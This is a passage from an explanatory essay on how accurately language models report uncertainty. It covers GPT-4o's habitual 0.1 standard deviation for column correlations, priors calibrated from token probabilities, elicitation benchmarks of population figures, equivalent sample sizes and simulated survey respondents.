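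The variance rule also does not prevent a forecast from having the wrong centre. The earlier meta-analysis for ManyBabies 1 had estimated the preference for infant-directed speech at 0.67 standard deviations, but the replication found 0.35. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to publication bias, in which positive results are published more often than negative ones. Correcting for it improved their forecasts more than the moderators did.

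## What do models mean by the standard deviation they report?

The prediction interval that Li and colleagues use for replications has one term for unexplained differences between studies and another for sampling error, so a reader can see how much each contributes. A language model that answers "0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.1" gives no such breakdown. The 0.1 could describe how much r varies between samples, how unsure the model is of ρ, or both combined. It could also be a number that often appears in sentences like that.

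Gong and Castro Fernandez looked into this because the standard deviations they got from GPT-4o were much too small for their purpose. They concluded that the model was reporting sampling variability, whereas they wanted its uncertainty about the relationship. Their evidence is suggestive, but a simpler explanation fits most of it equally well.

### The column pairs

Most of their data came from an earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?* (Trummer, 2023). Trummer collected 3,952 tables from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, and computed the correlations of about 59,000 pairs of numerical columns. Trummer then trained three small language models to decide from the column names alone whether a pair was strongly correlated, meaning at least 0.9 in either direction. The largest, RoBERTa, found 87% of the strongly correlated pairs. Of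 the pairs it flagged, 61% were strongly correlated, compared with about 17% of all the test pairs. Trummer noted that predicting the coefficient itself would be harder and left it for future work.

Gong and Castro Fernandez studied the harder version. They added Kaggle's summary of each table, had GPT-4o judge whether the column names were self-explanatory, and dropped pairs with names like "Unnamed: 0". They also dropped pairs whose correlation wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level, which left 7,045. From these they drew 200 pairs in each of ten equal bands of correlation between −1 and 1. They then added 96 pairs from a collection built for research on cause and effect, for a total of 2,096.

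They gave these pairs to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompt that asked for a standard deviation didn't include the number of rows or specify whether the answer should describe ρ or r.

### The same 0.1 for most pairs

GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 of the 2,096 pairs (74%). Its 95% intervals contained the observed correlation only 49.1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a 95% interval extends 0.196 to either side of the forecast. If the errors are normally distributed, 49.1% coverage at that width means their standard deviation was about 0.30, three times the reported 0.1.

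Sampling variability can account for only a small part of that. Even if every table had just 100 rows, the sampling variance would be 0.01, out of a total of 0.09. Most of the tables were probably larger. Trummer gives an average of 103,126 rows, and the standard error of r at that size is about 0.003. The average may not be typical, because Trummer limited each dataset to one megabyte, which leaves about ten bytes per row. Perhaps a few very long tables dominate the average, or the limit applied to compressed files. But even with 1,000 rows the standard error would be only 0.03. So 0.1 was too small for the total uncertainty and probably too large for the sampling part.

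The researchers also scored each forecast by its *information content*, −ln p(r), where p(r) is the probability density the forecast gave to the observed correlation. Lower scores are better. A forecast made with no knowledge, which treats all values from −1 to 1 as equally likely, has a density of 0.5 everywhere, so it always scores 0.69. GPT-4o's stated curves averaged 4.10, which is much worse.

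This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a forecast that misses by 0.1 scores −0.9 and one that misses by 0.5 scores 11.1. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the same misses score 0.03 and 0.78. A minority of bad guesses can therefore give a forecaster a terrible average score if it reports the same small standard deviation for every guess.

To test what GPT-4o predicts when column names carry no information, the researchers made up 50 pairs of names from random characters, such as "abc123" and "xzy987". The model predicted a correlation of exactly 0 for all 50 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them.

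The zero is reasonable, since nothing in the names favours either sign, but the 0.1 is too small. In Trummer's test data, about one in six numerical pairs had a correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value. Under a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, such a correlation is at least nine standard deviations from the mean and has a probability below one in a billion billion. As a prior for ρ, this distribution is about as informative as 100 rows of real data, which is far more information than a name like "xzy987" provides.

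This is the best evidence in the study that the 0.1 doesn't measure missing knowledge. If it did, it should have been much larger for random characters than for columns such as altitude and precipitation.

### A sample size of 100 or a round number?

Gong and Castro Fernandez trace the 0.1 to the standard error of r at zero correlation, 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.1005 for n = 100. They asked GPT-4o what sample size it assumes when estimating its uncertainty, and it answered 100 in all 50 test cases. They interpret this to mean that the model treats ρ as fixed and reports how much r would vary between samples of 100 rows. That would be aleatoric uncertainty, whereas a search for surprising correlations mainly needs epistemic uncertainty.

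The arithmetic is correct, but it's less clear that GPT-4o did any of it. Both 0.1 and 100 are round numbers that a model could produce out of habit. Asking for the sample size also presupposes that there was one. A model that had written 0.1 for no particular reason would still have to give a number, and 100 is an obvious choice, either as a default or by working backwards from 0.1. Getting the same answer 50 times adds little evidence if the prompts differed only in their random characters, because that is close to repeating a single observation.

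The formula also gives 0.1 only when the correlation is near zero. With 100 rows, it gives about 0.05 for a correlation of 0.7 and 0.02 for one of 0.9. The correlations in the benchmark are spread evenly from −1 to 1, yet GPT-4o reported a standard deviation of 0.1 for three quarters of them. It can't have been predicting values near zero for all of those, because always guessing zero would give an average error of about 0.5, and GPT-4o's average error in a closely related version of the task was 0.26. If GPT-4o was using the standard error at all, it was applying a rule of thumb for zero correlation, whatever correlation it predicted.

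Overconfidence also appeared in that related version, where the prompt asked only for the correlation and the researchers calculated the spread from the token probabilities with a standard statistical rule. The 95% intervals covered only 59.9% of the observed correlations. Because the prompt didn't ask for a standard deviation, a habit of assuming 100 rows can't explain why these intervals were too narrow.

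A sharper test would tell the model the number of rows and vary that number. The table below shows what a model should answer for two columns with meaningless names, depending on what its standard deviation measures. The table assumes, for illustration, that the model's uncertainty about ρ has a standard deviation of 0.30.

| Rows stated in the prompt | Sampling variability | A habit of writing 0.1 | Uncertainty about ρ | Both uncertainties combined |
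|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 401 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10,001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At about 100 rows, sampling variability and habit predict the same answer, so the original experiment can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ clearly at 26 or 10,001 rows, but Gong and Castro Fernandez didn't vary the number of rows.

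Even this test has a weakness, because a row count in the prompt could lead the model to use the formula. A model might use 1/√(n − 1) when the prompt gives n and write 0.1 by default when it doesn't. Answers that followed the formula would therefore show how the model interprets the request when it has a row count, but not that it assumes 100 rows without one. Stating the true correlation as well would help. If ρ is 0.8 and the table has 101 rows, only sampling variability remains and the right answer is 0.036. A model that still answered 0.1 would probably be doing so by default.

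The study establishes only that the standard deviation GPT-4o reported hardly changed with how much the model could know about a pair. "Sampling variability" is a plausible name for that number, but it may be too generous because it implies that the model calculated something.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on a 2026 model, so the finding about 0.1 rests on one version of GPT-4o that is now more than two years old. In the nearest later work, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models for priors on regression coefficients. For each column in a table, the model gave a mean and a standard deviation for the column's effect on an outcome such as house price.

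This task is close to the correlation task because Zou and Liu standardised all the variables. With a single predictor, the regression coefficient is then exactly the Pearson correlation. With several predictors the two differ, because each coefficient describes one predictor's effect with the others held fixed. The models' answers were closer to correlations than to the coefficients the prompt had asked for. On a diabetes dataset, the means they gave had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.97 with the single-predictor slopes, but only 0.44 to 0.61 with the requested coefficients.

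Zou and Liu also replaced the column names with labels such as "feature_1" and "feature_2", much as Gong and Castro Fernandez had used random characters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means at or near zero, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. With meaningful names, on three problems from physics and economics, the Gemini model's standard deviations averaged between 0.13 and 0.17. Unlike GPT-4o, it indicated more uncertainty when the column names were uninformative.

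Neither model defaulted to 0.1, which may be because they are newer or because of the prompt's wording. Zou and Liu's prompt asked for "an informative Gaussian prior", which to a statistician can only mean uncertainty about the coefficient itself, while GPT-4o's prompt left the meaning of the standard deviation open. We can't tell which explanation is right without testing both wordings on the same model.

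The newer models' answers still look like conventions. A mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 is a standard weak prior, and Zou and Liu use it as a baseline. Of the means the models gave, 98% were multiples of 0.05, and 306 answers contained only 28 different values. So all these models may supply a conventional number when they have no information, and the convention may depend on how the question is phrased. A larger conventional standard deviation is safer, but it doesn't make the intervals accurate in general. With real names, the 95% intervals covered from 10% to 100% of the coefficients, depending on the model and dataset.

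*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) infers a correlation without having the model write a number. It uses questions in which the model compares a third patient with two others, given an imprecise reading of one variable for the third patient and the value of a second. If the model treats the two variables as related, the second value should shift its answers, and the size of the shift gives the slope, ρ × s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two variables. Because the model writes no coefficient, a preference for round coefficients can't distort the result. The uncertainty around the resulting estimate of ρ has to be estimated separately.

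### Taking the width from data instead

Gong and Castro Fernandez solved their practical problem by no longer asking GPT-4o for a standard deviation. Their *logit-based calibrated prior* takes the forecast's centre from the model's token probabilities and most of the forecast's width from past errors.

The prompt asks for the correlation alone, and the token probabilities give a set of spikes, one for each likely answer. The formula that smooths them into a curve is

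f(r) = (1/Z) · Σ pⱼ · exp(−(r − rⱼ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Here rⱼ is a possible answer, pⱼ is its probability and σ is the width of the bell curves. The method truncates the sum to the range from −1 to 1, and Z rescales what remains so that the total probability is 1.

The researchers chose 0.4 for σ because it gave the lowest average information content on the 300 held-out correlations. If σ is too small, misses have very high information content, and if it's too large, the forecast spreads its density so widely that the right answer gets too little.

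Statisticians usually choose such widths with a formula like Scott's rule, which uses the spread and number of observations. Gong and Castro Fernandez point out that the rule assumes independent draws from the distribution of interest, whereas token probabilities describe a model's output. They still included it as a baseline, and the median width it produced was 0.08.

| Prior | Typical width | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average information content |
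|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations equally likely | – | 92.3% | 0.69 |
| Standard deviation stated by GPT-4o | 0.10 | 49.1% | 4.10 |
| Token probabilities with Scott's rule | 0.08 | 59.9% | 1.73 |
| Token probabilities with a fitted width | 0.40 | 89.2% | 0.27 |

Only the fitted version of the three GPT-4o priors scores better than the uniform prior. Its most probable value has the right sign for 78.8% of the pairs and differs from the observed correlation by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.51 for the uniform prior. The researchers also turned it into a yes-or-no classifier, which did better than a version of Trummer's RoBERTa that they had trained on a fifth of the benchmark. The fitted prior's coverage is still below 95%.

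They credit part of the improvement to dropping the assumption of a bell curve. A chi-square test rejected a bell curve for GPT-4o's token probabilities in 2,095 of 2,096 cases, but that result isn't very informative. The test compares a handful of spikes with a smooth curve, and it treats the probabilities as if they were counts from 1,000 draws. The 1,000 is arbitrary and the test statistic grows in proportion to it, so almost any lumpy distribution would fail. When the spikes are close together, smoothing them with a width of 0.4 produces something very close to a bell curve again.

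The width probably matters much more than the shape. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average information content is

ln(s√(2π)) + (mean squared error)/(2s²)

With s = 0.1, an average of 4.10 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.33. If the researchers had kept GPT-4o's guesses but replaced its 0.1 with 0.4, the average would have fallen to about 0.35, or slightly lower after truncating the distribution at −1 and 1. This calculation is rough because a quarter of the stated standard deviations weren't 0.1. The logit-based prior scores 0.27. The study has no baseline that combines the stated correlation with a fitted standard deviation, although that would be cheaper and would work with providers that don't release token probabilities.

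Token probabilities may still improve a forecast's central estimate. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models to rate words as human volunteers do, found that computing ratings from token probabilities instead of taking the printed answer raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.10.

The fitted 0.4 doesn't separate the two uncertainties either. The researchers chose it by comparing forecasts with observed values of r, so it includes uncertainty about ρ, sampling error in the tables and any systematic error in the model's forecasts. If the 300 tables were mostly large, sampling error contributes very little to the 0.4. The forecast for a new table with only 20 rows would then be too narrow, because the method can't account for the extra sampling error.

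### What the choice of pairs does to the results

All these coverage figures depend on which pairs are in the benchmark, and the benchmark isn't a random sample of real tables.

The significance filter works against cautious forecasts of zero. In a table of 100 rows, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value exceeds 0.197. A forecast of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from −0.196 to 0.196. That forecast can never count as correct for a 100-row table, because the filter removes every such table whose correlation falls inside the interval. The effect depends on table size, since with 10,000 rows the filter keeps correlations as small as 0.02.

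The filter also exaggerates the correlations that remain. If the true correlation is 0.2 and the table has 100 rows, only about half of all samples reach significance, and those average around 0.28. A model that predicted the true correlation exactly would look biased low when compared with those samples.

The benchmark also gives all ten correlation bands the same weight, to stop one kind of pair from dominating the results. A tenth of its Kaggle pairs therefore have correlations below −0.8. In Trummer's full collection, weak correlations are more common than strong ones, apart from a small rise at the extremes. A forecaster whose expectations match ordinary tables will therefore do worse on the benchmark than on ordinary tables. GPT-4o's stated intervals would probably have covered more than 49.1% in an unfiltered collection, because more of the pairs would have been close to zero.

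The requirement for clear names has the opposite effect, because it removes the pairs a model knows least about, for which even a width of 0.4 may be too narrow. Gong and Castro Fernandez advise refitting the width if the model, the prompt or the type of correlation changes. The width should also be refitted if the kind of table changes.

### Reversed contexts

A well-centred forecast could come from memory, because many of these relationships are common knowledge. To check, the researchers took 84 of the cause-and-effect pairs for which GPT-4o had predicted the right sign and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, for each one, describe an imaginary world where the relationship would be reversed. They read all 84 descriptions to make sure the reversal made sense and the text didn't give away the answer. GPT-4o then predicted each correlation again with the new description in the prompt.

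GPT-4o got the new sign right for 80 of the 84. In one of its mistakes, the description was of cars with unstable engines. Engines with more horsepower were more likely to fail catastrophically, so drivers accelerated gently. More horsepower should then go with a longer time to reach 100 km/h, which is a positive correlation. GPT-4o's explanation correctly stated that powerful cars would take longer, but then called this a strong negative correlation.

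This is good evidence that the centre of the forecast depends on the description, since a model that only recalled the usual correlation would have got nearly all of them wrong. It's weaker evidence about numerical accuracy. There are no data from invented worlds, so the researchers reversed the sign of the original correlation. If the real correlation was −0.7, they counted 0.7 as correct, though nothing in the story implies that figure. They report 92.9% coverage of these assigned values.

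The test can't show whether the model's uncertainty responds to context, because the method uses a width of 0.4 in both worlds. One would expect a forecaster to be less sure about exploding engines than about real cars.

### One width for every pair

Gong and Castro Fernandez defend the single width by arguing that GPT-4o is overconfident by a stable amount as long as the model, prompt and task stay the same. That may be true on average, but the amount could still vary widely between pairs.

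Suppose half the pairs are well known, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10, and half are obscure, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.45. The best single standard deviation for all pairs is about 0.33. The resulting 95% intervals would contain practically all of the well-known correlations and 84% of the obscure ones. Overall coverage would be 92%, close to the intended 95%, but the intervals would be more than three times too wide for the well-known pairs and too narrow for the obscure ones. The intervals in the study could easily have a similar problem despite their 89.2% coverage.

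There are signs that it does. When the researchers sorted their results by the observed correlation, the forecasts were best for strong positive correlations and worst for moderate negative ones, around −0.5. The model also underestimated strong correlations in both directions, which the researchers attribute to caution. This underestimation is hard to interpret because guesses based on incomplete knowledge vary less than the outcomes do, so sorting by outcome will always make the extremes look underestimated.

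Trummer's results provide a cleaner comparison, because they sort pairs by something the forecaster can see in advance. Among the quarter of pairs with the shortest names, 45% of those that RoBERTa flagged as strongly correlated really were, compared with 81% among the half with the longest names. Trummer suggested using name length to judge how far to trust a prediction. The same idea would work here. The researchers could fit one width for pairs with short names and another for pairs with long ones. They could also check whether GPT-4o's errors are larger when its token probabilities are more spread out and, if so, let the width grow with that spread. Either approach would need more than 300 held-out pairs to do well.

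The shared width also matters for the method's purpose, which is to pick out surprising correlations. If every forecast has roughly the same width, ranking correlations by surprise is nearly the same as ranking them by distance from the model's best guess. Distance alone works fairly well. In a test on Chicago's public data, the researchers mixed 15 correlations that experts had marked as worth investigating with 100 random ones. The experts had marked eight of the ten correlations the method ranked as most surprising, compared with six of the top ten in a ranking based on RoBERTa and none in a ranking by correlation size.

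But measured by distance, a miss of 0.4 counts the same for every pair. For a well-known pair with a typical error of 0.10, that miss is four standard deviations and probably means something is unusual about the data. For an obscure pair with a typical error of 0.45, it's less than one standard deviation and hardly worth an expert's time.

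## How accurate are models' stated intervals, and how much data are they worth?

GPT-4o's stated intervals for correlations contained the observed value about half the time. Models do no better on more familiar statistics, such as the percentage of a country's population with diabetes. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, published in April 2026, Luka Hobor and colleagues at the University of Zagreb asked eleven models 400 such questions. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure 9% to 44% of the time.

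A narrow interval also implies that the model's guess can replace a certain amount of real data. Several groups have measured how much such guesses actually replace, and it is usually a few observations.

### Four hundred population figures

The questions came in equal numbers from four sources: an international personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, country health statistics from the NCD-RisC network, and labour-market data from the jobs website Glassdoor. Hobor and colleagues calculated the answers for particular subgroups, so that the exact figures were unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

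Larger models did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value, and 42.6% of its intervals contained the true value. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of about 91%, and 9.5% of its intervals contained the true value.

More reasoning effort widened the models' intervals relative to their estimates, but didn't significantly change accuracy or coverage. The researchers tested this on the nine models that can reason before they answer, running them at low, medium and high effort where the provider allowed it. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, since its median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely moved. Some models looked better at low effort because they had skipped the hard questions. DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token allowance before answering and gave no valid answer to 89% of them.

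By contrast, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that more reasoning and larger size generally improved calibration across 15 models answering 200 multiple-choice questions. It measured calibration by the squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The two results are compatible because a model can use extra reasoning to check a multiple-choice answer for contradictions, but can't use it to work out how many Germans score very high on conscientiousness.

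In a small test, letting models look the figure up mostly didn't improve their predictions. Hobor and colleagues gave models web search on 25 questions from each source and reported results for four of the six models they had planned to test. Search gave the better prediction only 39.8% of the time. It raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error roughly halved, but this was on 32 questions and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

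The researchers suggest that search disrupts models that already know the subject well. That explanation doesn't fit Sonnet, whose median error at low effort in the main test was 80%, worse than GPT-5.2's 71%. Perhaps the models found published figures with slightly different definitions, such as another cut-off for "extremely high", and trusted them too much. The results for this test include errors but not coverage, so we don't know how search affects the intervals.

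### Sampling noise or a misread question?

The "true" figures also come from samples, so sampling error in the surveys could explain some of the misses. For a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share, and it is largest at p = 50%. Hobor and colleagues kept only groups above a minimum size, and they give 500 responses as an example. With 500 responses, the standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points. NHANES samples people in clusters, which usually adds error, but even if clustering doubled the variance, the maximum would rise only to 3.2 points.

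On the NHANES percentages, the models' median guess was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Sampling error is far too small to explain this 22.3-point gap, which is ten times the largest standard error for a single group of 500. Independent sampling errors would also tend to cancel out across many percentages.

Sampling noise could explain the extra misses only if the models knew the population percentages very precisely. Suppose a model's intervals described its knowledge of the population perfectly and all the extra misses came from samples of 500. For coverage to fall to 44%, the model would have to know each population percentage with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Opus's median error was much larger, at 23% of the true figure, or about 9 points if the true figure is 40%.

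The wording of the question is a more likely explanation. The researchers call their intervals credible intervals, but in their sample prompt they ask for "a 95% confidence interval". A model could reasonably interpret this as a survey's margin of error, which is ±4.3 points for a result of 40% among 500 people. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a median absolute error of 9 points, intervals of ±4.3 points contain the truth about 25% of the time. This is in the middle of the range the researchers observed.

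So a model might estimate its own uncertainty roughly correctly and still produce these results by answering a different question. Nobody has shown that this happened, because the study didn't vary the wording.

Mistakenly reporting a sample's margin of error can't be the whole explanation for models' overconfidence, because they are also overconfident about quantities that no survey measures. Epstein and colleagues used questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). The 99% intervals, which came from small models of 2024 and 2025, contained the correct answer 65% of the time on average.

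Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed GPT-4o mini's coverage, which was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model builds its interval from a random part of its belief distribution and treats that part as the whole. If that part holds a share β of the probability, a 99% interval will contain the truth 0.99β of the time, and coverage can never exceed β. With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59%, 62% and 64%, close to what they found. However, coverage would also stay flat if the model wrote intervals of its usual width whatever level was requested, so these results don't favour the theory over that explanation.

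### A prompt that names the parameter

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) removed much of the ambiguity by instructing the model to express "uncertainty about the population-level parameter, not the variation across individual observations". The model chose a type of distribution (normal, lognormal or beta) and supplied its parameters, which gives a full prior instead of three numbers.

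They built 178 statistics from NHANES, Glassdoor and PitchBook, a database of company finance. A program picked up to three conditions at random and averaged a variable over the rows that met them. One such statistic is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The program kept a statistic only if enough rows matched and the average differed from the overall average by at least 5% and by more than its standard error. The answer probably doesn't appear in a model's training data, but the model could get close by combining facts about diabetes, weight and age.

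Renda and colleagues compared each model's estimates with estimates from five randomly drawn rows of data, such as five patients or five job adverts. Their *error ratio* is the model's average absolute error divided by the average error of the five-row estimate. Most models were no more accurate than the five-row estimate, and some were significantly less accurate.

For the whole distribution they used the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

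CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to values up to x, y is the true value, and 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below the true value and 1 from there on. The score is the squared gap between F(x) and this step, added up over all x. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the quantity being forecast. Forecasts that are too narrow or too wide score worse. For example, if the forecast centres on 40% and the true value is 50%, a standard deviation of 2 points gives a score of 8.9, 10 points gives 6.0 and 30 points gives 8.3.

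CRPS penalizes overconfidence only mildly. If a model's errors follow a bell curve, its average score is 0.56 times their standard deviation when it states that standard deviation correctly, and 0.80 times, or 41% worse, when it claims perfect certainty. The information content that Gong and Castro Fernandez used would be infinite in the second case. CRPS mostly reflects how accurate the guesses are, although Renda and colleagues present it as their measure of calibration.

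The CRPS of OpenAI's o4-mini was 1.17 times that of the five-row estimate for NHANES, 1.01 times for PitchBook and 2.42 times for Glassdoor. Nearly all the other models' ratios were also above 1. Lower scores are better, so five rows of data usually gave a better distribution than the models did.

They also counted how often o4-mini's central guess was closer to the truth than an estimate from 5, 10, 20 or 30 rows.

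| Rows in the competing estimate | NHANES | PitchBook | Glassdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.3% | 50.8% | 37.0% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 50.8% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 47.3% | 49.2% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 50.8% | 8.7% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that the models' priors are worth about five observations. That is a fair average, but the figure varies widely between subjects. On health, o4-mini's guess wins about half the time against a sample of somewhere between 10 and 20 people. Its average CRPS is still worse than that of a five-person sample, presumably because a few bad misses raise the average. On salaries, it loses to a sample of five adverts most of the time, and its CRPS is 2.42 times as high. Because the error of a sample average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the guess is worth 5/2.42², or slightly less than one advert.

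The PitchBook column is odd, because a sample of 30 companies should be much harder to beat than a sample of five. My best explanation is that company funding is so extremely skewed that a few enormous deals dominate the average, and a sample of 30 usually contains none of them.

A prior can be weak by itself and still improve an estimate when combined with data. Starting from o4-mini's prior instead of a nearly flat one gave a closer final estimate in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the source and the number of rows. (These percentages count any improvement, however small.)

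Naming the parameter may have made the stated uncertainty more accurate. In the NHANES and Glassdoor questions, more than 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the centre of the best models' priors. That is below the 95% expected for a bell curve, but nearly double the best coverage in the Zagreb study, 44%, which drew on the same two sources. If errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.6 times the stated one at 80% coverage and 3.4 times at 44%. The models with the better coverage were older, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, so progress in models can't explain the difference.

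The comparison still doesn't show that the wording made the difference. The statistics are different, the 80% figure describes only the best models, and the longer prompt also made the model explain its reasoning about the range before giving numbers. Renda and colleagues tried three answer formats and found no consequential difference, but all three included the sentence about the population-level parameter. Asking the same models the same questions with both wordings would be an easy way to settle this.

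### Models that have the data

Coverage figures for the newest models seem to exist only for a different task, analysing data the model is given. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve models invented datasets with a story about where the data came from. Many tasks required the model to estimate the size of a causal effect, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion, and some required a 95% interval. The researchers knew the right answers because they had generated the data.

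The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Every model was weakest at stating intervals, and coverage fell short of 95% on both of the benchmark's exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval around it was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra was the best at deciding whether the data could answer the question, but it came fourth on the harder exam because of its intervals.

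These models had rows of data and could run code, so they could have calculated a standard error. The problem may be that an ordinary standard error leaves out some of the uncertainty. In the harder tasks, Leban and colleagues replaced some important variables with several noisy measurements of them. If an analyst reconstructs a variable from those measurements and then treats it as exact, the standard error will cover sampling error but not the error in the reconstruction. A model that did this would be repeating the earlier confusion by reporting only the uncertainty it has a formula for.

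### Converting a standard deviation into observations

The comparison with five rows measures what a prior is worth in practice. We can also calculate what a prior *claims* to be worth. If individuals vary with a standard deviation of s, the average of n of them has a standard error of s/√n. A prior for the population average with a standard deviation of τ is equally precise when s/√n = τ, which gives

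n₀ = s²/τ²

This is the prior's *equivalent sample size*. In the precipitation example, the standard deviation is 300 mm across stations and 50 mm for the prior on the national average, so the prior's stated precision is equal to that of an average over 300²/50² = 36 stations.

We can also use n₀ to combine the prior with real data. For bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average in which the prior counts as n₀ extra observations. If the prior mean is 800 mm, n₀ is 36, and 100 real stations average 860 mm, the combined estimate is (36 × 800 + 100 × 860)/136 = 844 mm, with a standard deviation of 300/√136 = 26 mm. If n₀ had been 3,600, the combined estimate would have been 802 mm.

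Other statistics have different standard error formulas. For a percentage, s² is p(1 − p). For a correlation near zero, the standard error is 1/√(n − 1), so n₀ = 1 + 1/τ².

| Prior | Standard deviation | Claimed equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Average precipitation | 50 mm | 36 stations |
| A share of about 40% | 2.2 points | about 500 people |
| A correlation near 0 | 0.1 | about 100 rows |
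| A correlation near 0 | 0.4 | about 7 rows |
| A correlation near 0.65 | 0.1 | about 34 rows |

When the predicted correlation is near zero, GPT-4o's default width of 0.1 corresponds to about 100 rows of data, and the width of 0.4 that Gong and Castro Fernandez fitted corresponds to about seven. For a strong correlation, a width of 0.1 corresponds to fewer rows, because strong correlations take less data to estimate with the same precision.

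A prior's true worth depends on its errors, and the equivalent sample size falls with their square. If errors are typically twice the stated standard deviation, the prior is worth a quarter of what it claims. The best coverage in the Zagreb study, 44%, implies errors 3.4 times as large as stated and a worth of about one eleventh of the claim. At 9% coverage it would be about one three-hundredth. (This assumes bell-shaped errors. With a few huge misses and many small ones, a single ratio describes the errors badly.)

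Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't add observations either. Zou and Liu collected 20 priors from the same model for the same regression problems and found that the average was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Errors in different answers had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99, and answers from Anthropic's and Google's models shared most of their errors too. If each answer's interval implies 36 stations' worth of data, a formula that treats 20 answers as independent would count 720 stations without making the estimate more accurate.

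Their prediction results also suggest how quickly a prior's advantage fades as real data accumulates. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for priors on what determines house prices, then used them to predict New York sales from May and June 2026, which the model couldn't have memorised. With 20 sales to learn from, the prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method. The advantage fell to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and was gone by 100. House prices were one of the model's better subjects. On 18 other problems with 20 rows of data each, the priors clearly helped on six and did real harm on four.

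### How many simulated people to believe

Some researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. They prompt the model with a profile, such as a person's age, religion and education, record its answer to a survey question, and repeat this with other profiles. The simulated answers look like a sample, but they don't come from people, so a confidence interval calculated as if they did may be misleading.

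A model can simulate any number of respondents, but adding more doesn't correct a biased estimate. Suppose 40% of real people would say yes to a question, but 60% of the model's simulated people do. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual 95% interval is 57% to 63%, and more answers only narrow it around the wrong number. The extra answers average out the randomness in decoding but don't reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty about real people.

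Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, solve this by limiting the number of simulated answers. They need a set of similar questions that real people have already answered. For each of these, they calculate an interval from the first k simulated answers:

simulated average ± z · s · √(C/k)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, and C is a safety factor, set to 2. They raise k step by step and stop just before the share of intervals that miss real people's average answer first exceeds 2.5%.

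The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages contain sampling error. When an interval misses the true population figure, about half the time the human average will lie even further from the interval than the true figure does. The miss is then certain to be visible, but otherwise it may go unnoticed. A true miss rate of up to 5% could therefore show up as only 2.5%.

In the example with 40% and 60%, the interval has to extend 20 points below its centre. When C is 2, it does so with up to 46 simulated answers. Dividing 46 by C gives 23, and a survey of 23 real people would also have an ordinary margin of error of about 20 points. Huang and colleagues call k/C the number of people the model is worth. They compare the model to a call centre with a fixed staff drawn at random from the population, where calling more often only gets you the opinions of the same staff.

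They tested eight models. On 385 opinion questions from Pew Research, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of any model. On 412 mathematics questions, where the models imitated pupils, every model was worth around 20 or fewer. On questions held back for testing, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often. The mathematical guarantee is weaker because it allows for an unlucky choice of questions. With the 231 opinion questions they used to choose k, it guarantees only about 86% coverage for a 95% interval.

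The figure of 58 is generous, because the experiments used a more cautious formula than the one above. It holds for any sample size, but it has an extra term that is large when k is small. At 58 people, that term alone adds ±0.36 on a scale of opinion from −1 to 1. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the full interval is ±0.55. By the ordinary formula, 58 real people would give a margin of ±0.13, and a margin of ±0.55 would take only three. Measured like the other priors in this section, GPT-4o's simulated public is therefore worth a handful of people, in line with the five observations that Renda and colleagues found.

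### Widening the intervals afterwards

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, we can measure by how much on questions with known answers and widen its new intervals to match. *Conformal prediction* does this and guarantees coverage without assuming anything about the distribution of the errors.

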